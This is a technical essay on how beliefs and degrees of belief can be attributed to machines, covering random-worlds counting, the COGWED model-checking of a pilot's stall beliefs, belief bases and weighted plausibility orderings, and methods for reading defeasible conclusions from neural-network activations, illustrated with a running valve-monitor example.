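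*Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (Grove, Halpern and Koller) explains why counting worlds often gives the same answers as maximizing entropy. With 100 patients and one property, about 10²⁹ worlds give the property to exactly half of the patients, while only about 1.7 × 10¹³ give it to exactly ten. As N grows, among the worlds that fit the knowledge base, those with the highest entropy far outnumber the rest. The connection seems to disappear once the language can express relations between individuals, such as one patient infecting another.

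Random worlds has the same weakness as the valve count. If the only property in the language is "white", the degree of belief that some object is white is 1/2. If the modeler divides "not white" into "red" and "blue", it drops to 1/3. Bacchus and colleagues call this a serious problem. One of several replies they consider is that the choice of vocabulary carries information. An engineer might list dirt and corrosion separately because both are common, in which case the extra state is evidence about how often sensors stick. But she might also do so only because they call for different spare parts.

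Another reply is to look for answers that don't depend on the vocabulary. Suppose half of all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Opus may or may not be one. One language has the basic terms "bird" and "flies", and another has "bird" and "flying bird". The degree of belief that Tweety flies is 1/2 in both languages, but the degree of belief that Opus is a bird is 1/2 in the first and 2/3 in the second. Bacchus and colleagues suggest that the information given doesn't justify any one value for Opus. The valve seems to me more like Opus than Tweety, since the list of states contains no statistics about sensors or lamps.

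In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller prove that any method of probabilistic inference that ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answers under every representation is essentially logical entailment. For the valve, entailment establishes only that the probability that it is closed is between 0 and 1. A modeler who wants a narrower answer has to let the way she describes the system affect it.

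Counting is also a poor way to learn from observations. Bacchus and colleagues consider a sample of birds of which 90% fly. In the most obvious representation, the random-worlds method still gives a degree of belief of 1/2 that a bird outside the sample flies. Similarly, a valve monitor could log 999 green lights, all with the valve closed. If the model contains one state for each of the three possibilities after that log, the monitor's degree of belief in "closed" at the next green light would still be 1/3.

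### Checking what a pilot believes

Computing degrees of belief by random worlds is intractable in general. COGWED is much easier to automate because it works with a finite list of states. To find the states in which an agent believes φ to degree at least x, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues first finds all the states in which φ is true. It then groups together the global states that look the same to the agent, computes the fraction of each group in which φ is true, and keeps the whole group if that fraction is at least x.

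This check takes time polynomial in the sizes of the formula and the model, though the model itself can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The prototype checked the dining cryptographers protocol in 0.12 seconds for three diners and in about seven and a half minutes for sixteen.

Their case study is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its Pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, had failed, and the pilots did not realize that the plane had stalled. Chen and colleagues adapted a simulation from NASA's Ames Research Center, dividing speed into five levels and other quantities about as coarsely. The pilot's local state contains the instrument readings, which can be wrong when a sensor fails. The system can reach about 160,000 states from normal cruising flight when sensor failures are injected in all combinations.

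Chen and colleagues then searched for states in which the plane is stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is below 5%. They found 25, and in five of them it is below 1.5%. In those five, frozen Pitot tubes have disabled the speed sensor, the nose is up, and the plane is so slow that the stall warning has switched itself off. If the pilot lowers the nose, the plane speeds up and the warning comes back on, so the correct response appears to cause a stall. They suggest adding an indicator for stalls at low speed. They do not intend the model as an accurate reconstruction of the accident.

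The search found a real design hazard, but the percentages depend on the grid. Suppose a pilot's readings fit 4 stalling states and 96 others, so the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is 4%. If the modeler used coarser levels that merged the 96 into 48, the degree would be 4/52, or 7.7%, and the search would miss the state. Chen and colleagues chose counting because the pilots do not know the components' failure rates. But counting gives each combination the same weight, and a pilot who doesn't know the rates may be confident that four simultaneous failures are rarer than none.

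### Transition probabilities and the discount β

COGWED's second version is for cases where the modeler can specify the probability of each starting state and of each transition from one state to the next. Together these probabilities determine πₙ, the probability distribution over states after n steps.

An agent that doesn't know how many steps have passed needs some way to combine the distributions for different n. Chen and colleagues consider the long-run distribution and reject it. Their example is a machine that starts out working, breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, and stays broken. The agent cannot tell the two states apart. In the long run the machine is broken with probability 1, but an agent without a memory has no reason to assume that infinitely many steps have passed. They therefore take a weighted average, with a discount β that is at least 0 and less than 1:

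π̂ = (1 − β)(π₀ + βπ₁ + β²π₂ + …).

The degree of belief in φ is the weight that π̂ gives to the states in S(ℓ) where φ is true, divided by the weight it gives to all of S(ℓ).

For the machine, the probability of still working after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. The weight on "working" is therefore

(1 − β)(1 + 0.9β + (0.9β)² + …) = (1 − β)/(1 − 0.9β).

Both states are in S(ℓ), so the total weight is 1, and the degree of belief in "broken" is

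1 − (1 − β)/(1 − 0.9β) = 0.1β/(1 − 0.9β).

The weights (1 − β)βⁿ are the probabilities of a random stopping time with an average of β/(1 − β) steps. So β amounts to an assumption about how long the machine has been running.

| β | Average number of steps | Degree of belief in "broken" | Belief at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | It is working |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.47 | Neither |
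| 0.99 | 99 | 0.91 | It is broken |

The machine, its failure rate and the agent's local state are the same in every row. Chen and colleagues write that β should suit the scenario and take into account the agents' capabilities and the structure of the system, which leaves the choice to the modeler, who may have good grounds for it. If an inspector has a 1% chance of arriving after each step, then 0.99 is the right value. But if he always comes after exactly ten steps, the probability that the machine is broken is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, whereas a discount with an average of ten steps gives 0.5. The shape of the weighting therefore matters as well as its average. An agent whose local state included a step counter would not need β.

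We can compute π̂ by inverting a matrix, since π̂ = (1 − β)α(I − βP)⁻¹, where α holds the starting probabilities, P holds the transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. The computation time grows at most as the cube of the number of states. Chen and colleagues' implementation took about 10 seconds for 1,000 states and about 26 minutes for 10,000.

The missing clock causes a well-known dispute in philosophy. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of each waking. The dispute is over how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) compares two general rules. One divides each run's probability among the moments in that run that the agent cannot tell apart, which gives 1/2. The other gives every such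 moment the full probability of its run and then rescales, which gives 1/3. Halpern connects the first answer to counting experiments, since the coin lands heads in half of them, and the second to counting wakings, since only a third of them follow heads.

If the two possible wakings come at steps 1 and 2, COGWED's formula gives a degree of belief in heads of 1/(2 + β). This approaches 1/2 as β goes to 0 and 1/3 as β goes to 1, so choosing β also means choosing an answer between those of the two sides.

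### Choices that have no probabilities

Some steps have no known probability. An operator may or may not service the sensor, and an attacker may or may not cut a wire. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, deal with such choices by assigning them to an imaginary adversary:

1. Separate the choices that have probabilities from those that do not.
2. Fix an adversary, meaning a complete rule for making the choices without probabilities.
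3. Put a probability measure on the runs that remain, which now differ only by chance.
4. Condition that measure on the agent's local state.
5. Repeat this for the other adversaries. The agent knows that φ has probability at least x if this is true for every adversary it cannot rule out.

Suppose that when the light is green, the valve is closed in 90% of cases if the operator services the sensor and in 60% if he doesn't. If the monitor's local state is compatible with either policy, the monitor knows only that the probability of "closed" is at least 0.6. To get a single number, the modeler would need a probability for the operator's choice, which she doesn't have.

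For agents without clocks, Halpern and Tuttle add another adversary, which chooses when the agent must bet. If the bet is placed at step n, the probability that the machine that breaks is already broken is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 0 at the start and approaches 1 later, so if the adversary may choose any time, the agent knows nothing useful about the probability. The definite figures in the table above all depend on β.

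Later work still uses this separation. *Model Checking for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems* gives the adversary's role to schedulers that must respect what agents can distinguish. Checking formulas about time and knowledge is then undecidable in general, but decidable if the scheduler's choices cannot depend on the past. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) defines probabilities relative to what the adversary cannot distinguish, and uses separate relations for the processes' own knowledge. A probability in a model of several machines therefore need not be any machine's degree of belief.

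### Measured frequencies for the valve

Suppose engineers have records showing that, out of every 100 times the light turns green, the valve is closed and the sensor working 90 times, the sensor is stuck 6 times, and the lamp is miswired 4 times. The monitor's degree of belief in "closed" is then 0.9 instead of the 1/3 from counting states. It also no longer depends on how the modeler divides the states. Splitting the stuck-sensor state into 4 cases caused by dirt and 2 by corrosion leaves the figure for "closed" at 0.9.

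The modeler has to decide which frequency to use. If a stuck sensor keeps the light green ten times as long as the other two situations do, the valve is closed for only 90/154, or about 58%, of the total green time. She also has to choose a reference class, the set of cases her statistics come from. Bacchus and colleagues discuss the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with suitable statistics. That advice doesn't help if she has figures for this plant and for valves in winter, but none for this plant in winter.

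Even the best frequencies describe the equipment, as the circuit's failure records do, and the monitor need not represent them. If the plant bought better sensors and the number of stuck sensors fell from 6 to 3, the monitor's degree of belief would rise to 90/97, or about 0.93, though nothing in the monitor had changed.

Knowledge, as defined for machines, also depends on the surroundings, and the frequencies are a good measure of what a green light indicates. But a degree of belief defined as the frequency can never be too high or too low. If the monitor displayed "closed, 99.9% certain" with every green light, its degree of belief would still be 0.9 by this definition, and we couldn't call it overconfident. If the monitor instead stored its own estimates of these frequencies and used them to decide when to raise an alarm, those estimates could be wrong.

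The frequencies also don't determine the threshold for belief. The monitor believes that the valve is closed if the threshold is 0.85, but not if it is 0.9, because its degree of belief has to exceed the threshold. An engineer might set the threshold according to the consequences of a mistake, requiring a higher degree of belief before someone opens the pipe than before someone fills in a logbook. Those consequences fall on the people at the plant, and neither the failure records nor the monitor's state contains them.

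## Agents that store what they find plausible

The valve monitor's local state was only the color of its light, so everything else its beliefs depended on had to come from outside the machine. An engineer can also build a machine that stores a set of plausible situations, or a ranking of them, in its memory. Two such machines can have the same sensor readings but different beliefs because they store different sets or rankings.

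### A robot that mistakes its position

Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Knowledge, Belief and Certainty*, describe agents of this kind. Each global state has four parts:

- v, the visible part of the environment
- i, the invisible part of the environment
- p, the agent's perception of the visible part, which can be wrong
- P, a stored set of invisible parts that the agent finds plausible

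The last two make up the agent's local state. The truth conditions are:

- The agent **knows** φ if φ is true in every situation whose visible part is v.
- The agent is **certain** of φ if φ is true in every situation whose visible part is p.
- The agent **believes** φ if φ is true in every situation whose visible part is p and whose invisible part is in P.

The agent believes everything it is certain of, because belief requires a claim to hold in fewer situations than certainty does. Both its certainties and its beliefs can be false, since p can differ from v.

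One example is a robot on four squares arranged two by two. Only the top right square, (1,1), is dirty. The robot moves to a neighboring square at each step, but its direction sensor is broken, so it can mistake its square for the one diagonally opposite. The environment has a visible part, which is the robot's position, and an invisible part, which is 1 if the robot's square is dirty and 0 if it is clean.

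Suppose the robot is at the bottom left, (0,0), perceives itself at (1,1), and stores P = {1}. It knows that its square is clean, because that is true in every situation where it is at (0,0). It is certain that its square is dirty, because that is true in every situation where it is at (1,1), and so it believes this too. It is also certain that it knows the square is dirty. But it does not know that it is certain, because a robot at (0,0) might instead have perceived its position correctly.

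This is an odd use of "knows". Su and colleagues explain that the agent knows what it could perceive if its sensors were good enough. Under the definition based on local states, the robot does not know whether its square is dirty, since it can have the same perception and stored set at (0,0) and at (1,1). That definition describes the robot's information better, because nothing in the robot registers that it is at (0,0). Su and Sattar's follow-up, *An Extended Interpreted System Model for Epistemic Logics* (2008), also studies agents that perceive the visible environment incorrectly.

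### Two readings of the same set

Su and colleagues explain in prose what each value of P means. Their explanation agrees with their truth condition for belief in two of four cases. The table is for a system that contains both a clean and a dirty situation at the position the robot perceives.

| Stored set P | Meaning according to the prose | Belief according to the truth condition |
|---|---|---|
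| {1} | The square is dirty | The square is dirty |
| {0} | The square is clean | The square is clean |
| {} | The robot has no idea | The robot believes everything |
| {0, 1} | The robot has contradictory beliefs | The robot has no opinion |

If P is {0, 1}, the robot has to consider both clean and dirty situations, so it has no belief about which kind it is in. If P is empty, the robot believes everything, as the valve monitor did when its light flashed. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the general rule that, in models of this type, an agent has inconsistent beliefs exactly when no state is accessible to it.

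The truth condition is the one to follow when using the logic, because the proofs rely on it. It treats P as a list of *possibilities* that the robot has not dismissed, so adding an item can only take beliefs away. The prose would make sense if P instead listed the *claims* the robot accepts. Adding an item would then give the robot more beliefs, an empty list would mean it accepts no claims, and a list with both values would mean it accepts two conflicting claims.

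The contents of memory don't determine what the robot believes until we add a reading rule, which specifies which beliefs each stored pattern represents. How the program uses the set can favor one rule. If the program starts with both values and deletes one when the evidence rules it out, the set is a list of possibilities. If it starts with an empty set and adds a value whenever a report comes in, the set is a list of claims.

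Another problem with the example shows that the stored set also depends on which situations the modeler includes. Su and colleagues require P to be {1} whenever the robot perceives itself in the top row, intending it to believe that those squares are dirty. (Their prose mentions the two squares on the right, but their formula uses the vertical coordinate. The problem arises either way.) Suppose the robot perceives itself at the top left, (0,1). That square is always clean, so the system has no situation in which the robot is there and the square is dirty. The robot therefore believes everything, including that its square is clean.

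The modeler can give the robot the intended false belief only by adding situations in which the top left square is dirty, although it never is. Under the definition of knowledge that Su and colleagues use, a robot on that square would then no longer know that the square is clean.

### Computing the possibilities from stored sentences

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, starts from a list of claims and gives an exact rule for turning it into a set of possibilities. He objects that the usual models of belief take the situations an agent considers possible as given, without explaining where they come from. In his account they come from the agent's belief base, which is a set of stored formulas:

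1. The agent explicitly believes a formula if the formula is in its belief base.
2. The agent considers a situation possible if every formula in its belief base is true there.
3. The agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true in all the situations it considers possible within a given context.

The context is a set of situations that represents the agents' common ground, meaning what they all take for granted. In one of Lorini's examples, two agents each store p, and "p implies q" is in their common ground. Both implicitly believe q, though neither has stored it. The first agent also stores that the second explicitly believes p, so it implicitly believes that the second implicitly believes q.

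Suppose the valve monitor's belief base contains "the light is green" and "if the light is green, the valve is closed", and the context contains w1 (valve closed), w2 (sensor stuck, valve open) and w3 (lamp miswired, valve open). Both formulas are true only in w1, so the monitor implicitly believes that the valve is closed. If it stored only the first formula, it would consider all three situations possible and have no belief about whether the valve is closed. If its second formula were instead "if the light is green, the sensor is stuck", it would believe that the valve is open.

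These monitors differ in their memories, so the modeler no longer has to choose a normality set. An engineer may have typed in the second formula, but the belief is still the monitor's own, just as a student can hold a belief that came from a teacher. The stored formula has an advantage over a stipulated prior, which the machine might not contain in any form.

The modeler still supplies the context and the meanings of the symbols. She can contribute less to the context by using the universal model described in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (de Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2023), which contains every combination of basic facts and belief bases that the agents' vocabularies allow. Supplying the meanings is harder to avoid. If the monitor's memory contains the symbol V7, someone has to establish that V7 means that a valve is closed before anyone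 can tell which situations make it true.

Explicit beliefs depend on the exact wording of the formulas. An agent can explicitly believe p and q separately without explicitly believing "p and q". Implicit beliefs include all such consequences, but they need not include any beliefs about the agent's own beliefs. An agent that stores only p considers possible every situation in the context that makes p true, including those where its own belief base is empty. It therefore need not believe that it believes p. Lorini leaves versions with such self-knowledge to later work.

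### An ordering made of stored weights

A belief base that contains both "the valve is closed" and "the valve is open" leaves no situation possible, so the agent believes everything. A ranking can avoid this. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Graded Belief* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2021) introduces operators for what an agent would believe if it removed k pieces of information from its belief base. The strength of a belief is the largest k for which the agent can lose any k pieces and still deduce it.

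Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025), in *Graded Distributed Belief*, attach a weight to each stored formula. The implausibility of a situation is then the total weight of the stored formulas that are false in it:

implausibility(s) = Σ weight(α), summed over the stored formulas α that are false in s.

This gives a plausibility ordering from the agent's own data. Suppose the monitor stores "the sensor works" with weight 3 and "the lamp is wired correctly" with weight 2. It then receives a report that the valve is open and stores that.

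| Situation | Before the report | Report has weight 1 | Report has weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1: valve closed | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| w2: sensor stuck, valve open | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| w3: lamp miswired, valve open | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the monitor believes whatever is true in the most plausible situation, it still believes that the valve is closed after a report of weight 1, but after a report of weight 4 it believes that the lamp is miswired and the valve is open.

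Even when an agent stores weights, a modeler needs a rule for reading beliefs from them, because the same weights could be read in another way. The basic belief operator of Lorini and Rozplokhas covers only situations with implausibility 0, and after either report there are none. On that reading, the monitor's beliefs are contradictory, and the weights measure how much information it would have to give up to make them consistent. Lorini and Rozplokhas use this to measure disagreement in a group, after adding up the weights that its members give to each formula.

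The ordering also depends on how the agent divides its information into formulas. Suppose one agent stores "the valve is closed", and another stores both that and "it is not the case that the valve is not closed". The two formulas mean the same thing, but the second agent can lose either and keep its belief, so its belief is stronger by the count of removable pieces. Counting states had a similar weakness, since a modeler could change the result by splitting a state in two. Here, though, an engineer can look up the division in the machine's memory.

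### What a model checker can work out

When an agent stores its beliefs as formulas, a program can compute what follows from them. De Lima and colleagues built a model checker for "only believing". An agent only believes φ if the situations it considers possible are exactly those in the context where φ is true, so φ sums up everything it believes.

They tested it on a hiring committee. Each member votes in secret for one candidate and may not vote for a past co-author. A candidate who gets at least one vote receives an interview. Each member stores these rules, the list of candidates who get interviews and his or her own vote. Suppose there are three members and three candidates, each member has written papers with the candidate of the same number, and candidate 1 gets no votes. Member 2 can't vote for candidate 2 and so must have chosen candidate 3. By the same reasoning, member 3 must have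 chosen candidate 2. Member 1 can therefore work out every vote, while the other two can't tell how member 1 voted. The model checker confirmed that this sums up what the members believe about the votes.

With ten members the model has 2^8940 states, and the check took about a quarter of a second on a laptop. That time slightly overstates the method's speed, because the formula is false for more than three members and a single counterexample is enough to finish the check. A simpler program that went through the states one by one could not solve any case within ten minutes. The check took much longer when member 1 also stored what member 2 explicitly believes and the formula included beliefs about beliefs. It then took 91 seconds with eight members and failed with nine.

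In general, this kind of model checking is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Deciding whether a formula is true in all the systems of Su and colleagues is equally hard. Deciding this is no harder than in ordinary propositional logic if the visible environment determines what the agent perceives and the agent is always certain about its own beliefs.

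These computations establish what the stored formulas imply, but the agent may never draw those conclusions. Committee member 1 might store all the rules and never work out how the others voted. Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, in *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, therefore model how an agent with limited resources forms explicit beliefs through perception and inference. The conclusions a machine has drawn matter more for predicting what it will do than everything its memory implies.

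### When a store deserves the name "beliefs"

By Lorini's definition, an agent explicitly believes whatever is in its belief base, even if it never uses the base for anything. Suppose a programmer gives the valve monitor a file called "beliefs", writes "the valve is closed" in it, and never lets any other part of the program read the file. Deleting the sentence would not change anything the monitor does, so it would be strange to say that the monitor believed the valve was closed, or that it lost that belief when the sentence was deleted.

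A machine's stored beliefs should at least affect what it does. Laverny and Lang's *From Knowledge-Based Programs to Graded Belief-Based Programs, Part I* studies programs in which they do. A typical instruction has the machine take one action if its belief that φ is high and otherwise use a sensor to find out more, so changing the stored degree of belief can change the action.

If a flag called "valve closed" does nothing but start a pump, we could rename it "start the pump" without losing any information about the machine. The original name is more appropriate if the flag also combines with other stored items. Together with "if the valve is closed, pressure will rise", it should lead the machine to expect higher pressure, and a reading of falling pressure should count against it. An engineer can test for this by editing one item and checking whether the machine's other conclusions and its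 actions change as they should given the item's supposed meaning.

The same test can support a reading rule, but it may not yield a single rule for the whole machine. Suppose two programmers work on the robot, one following the prose of Su and colleagues and the other following their truth condition. The first writes a cleaning routine that inspects the square when P is empty, which treats the robot as undecided. The second writes a reporting routine that answers yes to any question when P is empty, which treats the robot as believing that the square is dirty. Neither reading of the robot's beliefs fits both routines.

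If a store passes the test under one reading rule, an engineer can check a report against it fairly easily. When the monitor reports that the valve is closed, the engineer checks whether the monitor's belief base contains or implies that sentence.

### Why a trained network has no such component

The designer of a belief base decides in advance where the beliefs are stored and what the symbols mean, but nobody does this for the internal numbers of an ordinary neural network. Training adjusts some of these numbers, called weights (unrelated to the weights on stored formulas), to improve the network's outputs. It need not produce a separate list of formulas or plausible situations, and it does not label any number "the valve is closed". One weight can contribute to the outputs for many unrelated inputs, so there is no obvious entry to edit when testing for a particular belief.

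Developers can attach a labeled component to a learned system. Engesser, LeMarre and colleagues (2025) combine reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, with a shield based on the logic of knowledge and belief. In their experiments, the shield protected the agent from harm and made what it learned more useful. But the component's labels do not apply to anything in the learned part. A language model might likewise keep a file of notes headed "beliefs", and the same editing test can check whether the model relies on them.

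A network could still contain unlabeled information that functions as a belief base. To find it, researchers have to look for a rule for reading beliefs from the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) or infer its beliefs from how it acts.

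## Orderings read from a neural network's activations

Since the early 1990s, researchers have read conclusions of the form "if α, then normally β" from the regular ways a neural network's activations change with its input. Such conclusions are defeasible, meaning further information can overturn them. Plausibility orderings yield conclusions of the same form, because an agent that learns α believes whatever is true in the most plausible situations where α is true. So if a network's conclusions match those of some ordering, a modeler might be able to take the ordering from the network instead of supplying it herself.

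### Settling into a stable state

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, study networks whose units excite and inhibit one another. Each unit has an activity between 0 and 1. When such a network receives an input, it updates its activities repeatedly until they stop changing, and the final pattern can contain more than the input did. Balkenius and Gärdenfors treat the additions as default assumptions that fill in missing information. Their procedure has three steps:

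1. Represent a piece of information α as a minimum activity for each unit.
2. Keep every unit at or above its minimum for α while the network updates.
3. When the activities stop changing, check whether every unit has reached its minimum for β. If so, α normally gives β.

Without the constraint in step 2, a network can lose part of its input as it settles. Balkenius and Gärdenfors write that such a network "does not always believe what it sees". Cohen and Grossberg proved that many networks settle if the connection between any two units is equally strong in both directions.

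Suppose three units stand for "the light is green", "the valve is closed" and "the sensor is stuck". The green unit excites the closed unit, and the stuck unit inhibits it more strongly. If the input turns on only the green unit, the closed unit comes on too. If the input also turns on the stuck unit, the closed unit stays off, so adding information removes a conclusion. The same happens in a similar four-unit network that Balkenius and Gärdenfors describe.

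### Rules that an ordering would have to obey

Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic, because the set of conclusions can shrink as the information grows. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, organize its rules into several systems. Four rules matter here:

- **And.** If α normally gives β and also normally gives γ, it normally gives both together.
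- **Cut.** If α normally gives β, and α and β together normally give γ, then α alone normally gives γ.
- **Cautious monotony.** If α normally gives β and also normally gives γ, then α and β together still normally give γ.
- **Or.** If α normally gives γ, and β normally gives γ, then "α or β" normally gives γ.

For example, suppose a green light normally means that the valve is closed and the pipe is cool. Cautious monotony implies that an engineer who sees the green light and then confirms that the valve is closed should still expect a cool pipe. The rule does not apply if she discovers that the sensor is stuck, because she did not expect that.

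Conclusions that come from a plausibility ordering always obey these rules. Kraus and colleagues also prove that any set of conclusions that obeys their system P, which consists of these four rules and a few basic ones, comes from some ordering of situations. That ordering may leave some pairs unranked.

Settling networks automatically satisfy the And rule, but some violate the other rules. Balkenius and Gärdenfors give an example with four units. Units 1 and 2 excite each other with strength 1, units 1 and 4 with strength 2, and units 3 and 4 with strength 3. Units 2 and 3 inhibit each other with strength 10. If the input turns on unit 1, units 2 and 4 come on next. Unit 4 then excites unit 3, but unit 2 is already suppressing it. If the input turns on unit 4 instead, units 1 and 3 come on, and unit 3 suppresses unit 2.

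No plausibility ordering can reproduce these results. Each unit stands for a statement. Unit 1 normally leads to unit 4, so in any matching ordering, statement 4 is true in all the most plausible situations where statement 1 is true. Unit 4 also normally leads to unit 1, so the reverse holds too. The most plausible situations for the two statements must therefore be the same and support the same conclusions. But in the network, only unit 1 leads to unit 2, and only unit 4 leads to unit 3.

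The failure depends on how the units add up their inputs. Balkenius and Gärdenfors also simulated "shunting" networks, in which excitation has less effect the closer a unit is to full activity, and inhibition has less effect the closer it is to zero. With shunting, the four-unit network settles at activities of 1.00, 0.12, 0.71 and 1.00 whether the input turns on unit 1 or unit 4. Every shunting network they simulated passed this test, but they did not prove that all such networks would.

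Balkenius and Gärdenfors also describe a network that breaks the Or rule. Units 1 and 2 together turn on unit 4, and so do units 2 and 3, but unit 2 alone does not. They define "or" as what two patterns have in common, which here is unit 2. This failure is less serious, because "unit 2 is on" is weaker than "one of the two pairs is on". An ordering could easily give these results if the most plausible situations with unit 2 on had units 1 and 3 off.

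### Leitgeb's theorems

Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* proves exact results for a simpler kind of network, the inhibition net. Its units are either on or off, and its connections have no weights. Inhibition acts on connections instead of units. A unit is on if the input turns it on, or if an active unit excites it through a connection that no active unit is blocking.

In one of Leitgeb's examples, unit 1 excites units 2 and 3, and unit 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. With unit 1 as input, the net settles with units 1, 2 and 3 on. With units 1 and 4 as input, it settles with 1, 3 and 4 on. For each input, a finite net whose connections form no loops always settles in exactly one pattern, whatever state it starts in. A net with loops may never settle. In another of Leitgeb's examples, two units switch on and off together forever.

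Suppose a net settles in a unique stable pattern, and a unit that is active in that pattern is then added to the input. Leitgeb proves that if the net still settles in a unique stable pattern, it is the same one. The old pattern already includes the added unit, so it remains stable under the larger input, and the net has no other stable pattern. These nets therefore obey both Cut and cautious monotony.

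Leitgeb adds an interpretation that assigns contents of belief to whole patterns of activity. Each of five systems studied by Kraus and colleagues is then sound and complete for some class of interpreted nets, meaning that all nets in the class obey the system's rules and that the rules capture every general principle these nets obey. Loop-free nets match a system called CL, which lacks the Or rule. To match system P, a net must also meet the condition that turning on more units in a chosen set never turns on another unit in that set. The conclusions of such a net therefore fit some ordering of situations, but only once someone has supplied the interpretation.

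Obeying the rules is also weak evidence that a system has beliefs. Leitgeb's *Interpreted Dynamical Systems and Qualitative Laws* obtains similar results for any suitable system whose states have been paired with logical formulas, with examples that include logic programs, evolutionary systems and neural networks. Few people would say that an evolving population has beliefs, even if a biologist could pair its states with formulas so that it obeyed the rules.

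### Ranking inputs by activation

Many classifiers do not settle in this way. An input passes once through layers of units, from the input layer through hidden layers to the output. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, show how to get rankings from such a multilayer network after training:

1. Choose a finite set of inputs, such as the training and test cases.
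2. Give a name C to each unit of interest, and count an input as a C if it activates that unit.
3. Rank one input above another for C if it activates the unit more.
4. Call the top-ranked inputs typical Cs.
5. To check whether typical Cs are Ds, look at each typical C and see whether it also activates unit D.

The last step is model checking, which here means searching a finite list. The ranking of inputs can differ from one category to another. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) gives an example in which one input is more typical than another as a horse but less typical as a zebra. The paper also covers self-organizing maps, which are networks that place similar inputs close together on a grid. In these networks, an input is more typical of a category the closer it is to the map's representation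 of that category.

Suppose a network receives sensor readings from the plant and has units named "closed", "low flow" and "warm pipe". The activations for three sets of readings, invented for this example, are:

| Input | Closed | Low flow | Warm pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| b | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |

All three inputs count as closed, and a is the typical one. Input a activates the low-flow unit, so typical closed cases are low-flow cases, even though c is an exception. Typical closed cases are not warm-pipe cases, because a does not activate the warm-pipe unit.

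Combined categories need a further rule. Giordano and Theseider Dupré's first version merges the rankings, so that one input ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every ranking and higher on at least one. If the rankings are for "closed" and "warm pipe", b is higher on one and c on the other, so both are typical of "closed and warm". Since c is not a low-flow case, not all typical members of this category are low-flow cases. Another version treats activations as degrees of membership and can give each input the lower of its two degrees, which is 0.60 for b and 0.20 for c. Only b is then typical, so all typical members are low-flow cases.

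Giordano and Theseider Dupré also translate the network itself into weighted statements. For each connection from unit D to unit C, they write "typical Cs are Ds" and attach the connection's weight, which can be negative. An input's score for C is then

score(x) = Σ weight(D) × activation of D by x, summed over the units D that feed into C.

The network computes C's activation from this same sum. If the activation rises whenever the sum does and is always above zero, ranking inputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by activation. The rankings therefore fit the network's weights for any set of inputs, so this fit gives no reason to prefer one set to another.

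### Checks on trained networks

Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, tested the method on small networks from a 1991 comparison of learning algorithms. The networks classify imaginary robots by six features, coded as 17 binary inputs. One network, with three hidden units, had learned perfectly to accept robots that have a red jacket or whose head and body are the same shape. The method confirmed that the inputs typical of the network's output unit all satisfy this rule. It correctly rejected two stronger rules, each of which left out part of the original. For one hidden unit, it showed that typical inputs have a red jacket, or neither a round head nor a round body.

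These checks round activations to a fixed number of levels. A second network, trained on data with some wrong labels, wrongly rejected some robots. With two levels, all rejected robots counted as equally typical, including those rejected by mistake, so the statement "typical rejected robots break the rule" was false. With six levels, the mistaken rejections did not reach the top level, and the statement was true.

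*Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment, which used 5,975 images of people showing surprise, fear, happiness or anger. Software estimated how strongly various facial muscles were contracting, and a network with hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units learned to name the emotion from these estimates. The check used the 1,194 test images as inputs, with activations rounded to fifths.

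Of these images, 255 were typical of happiness. The muscle that pulls up the corners of the lips had an intensity of at least 3/5 in all but one of them, and at least 4/5 in all but 35. So the network's clearest cases of happiness are nearly all smiles, as psychologists would expect. The rounding allowed this many images to tie for the top. Without it, the only typical images might have been a few with slightly higher activations.

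Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2023), in *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation*, used a smaller network that only distinguishes happiness from its absence. They checked all 131,072 (2¹⁷) combinations of 17 on/off inputs, rather than a set of images, to see whether typical happy inputs always include at least one of two muscle movements associated with smiling. Four of the 1,446 typical inputs did not. None of those four combinations occurs in the data set, so checking the data alone would have missed them.

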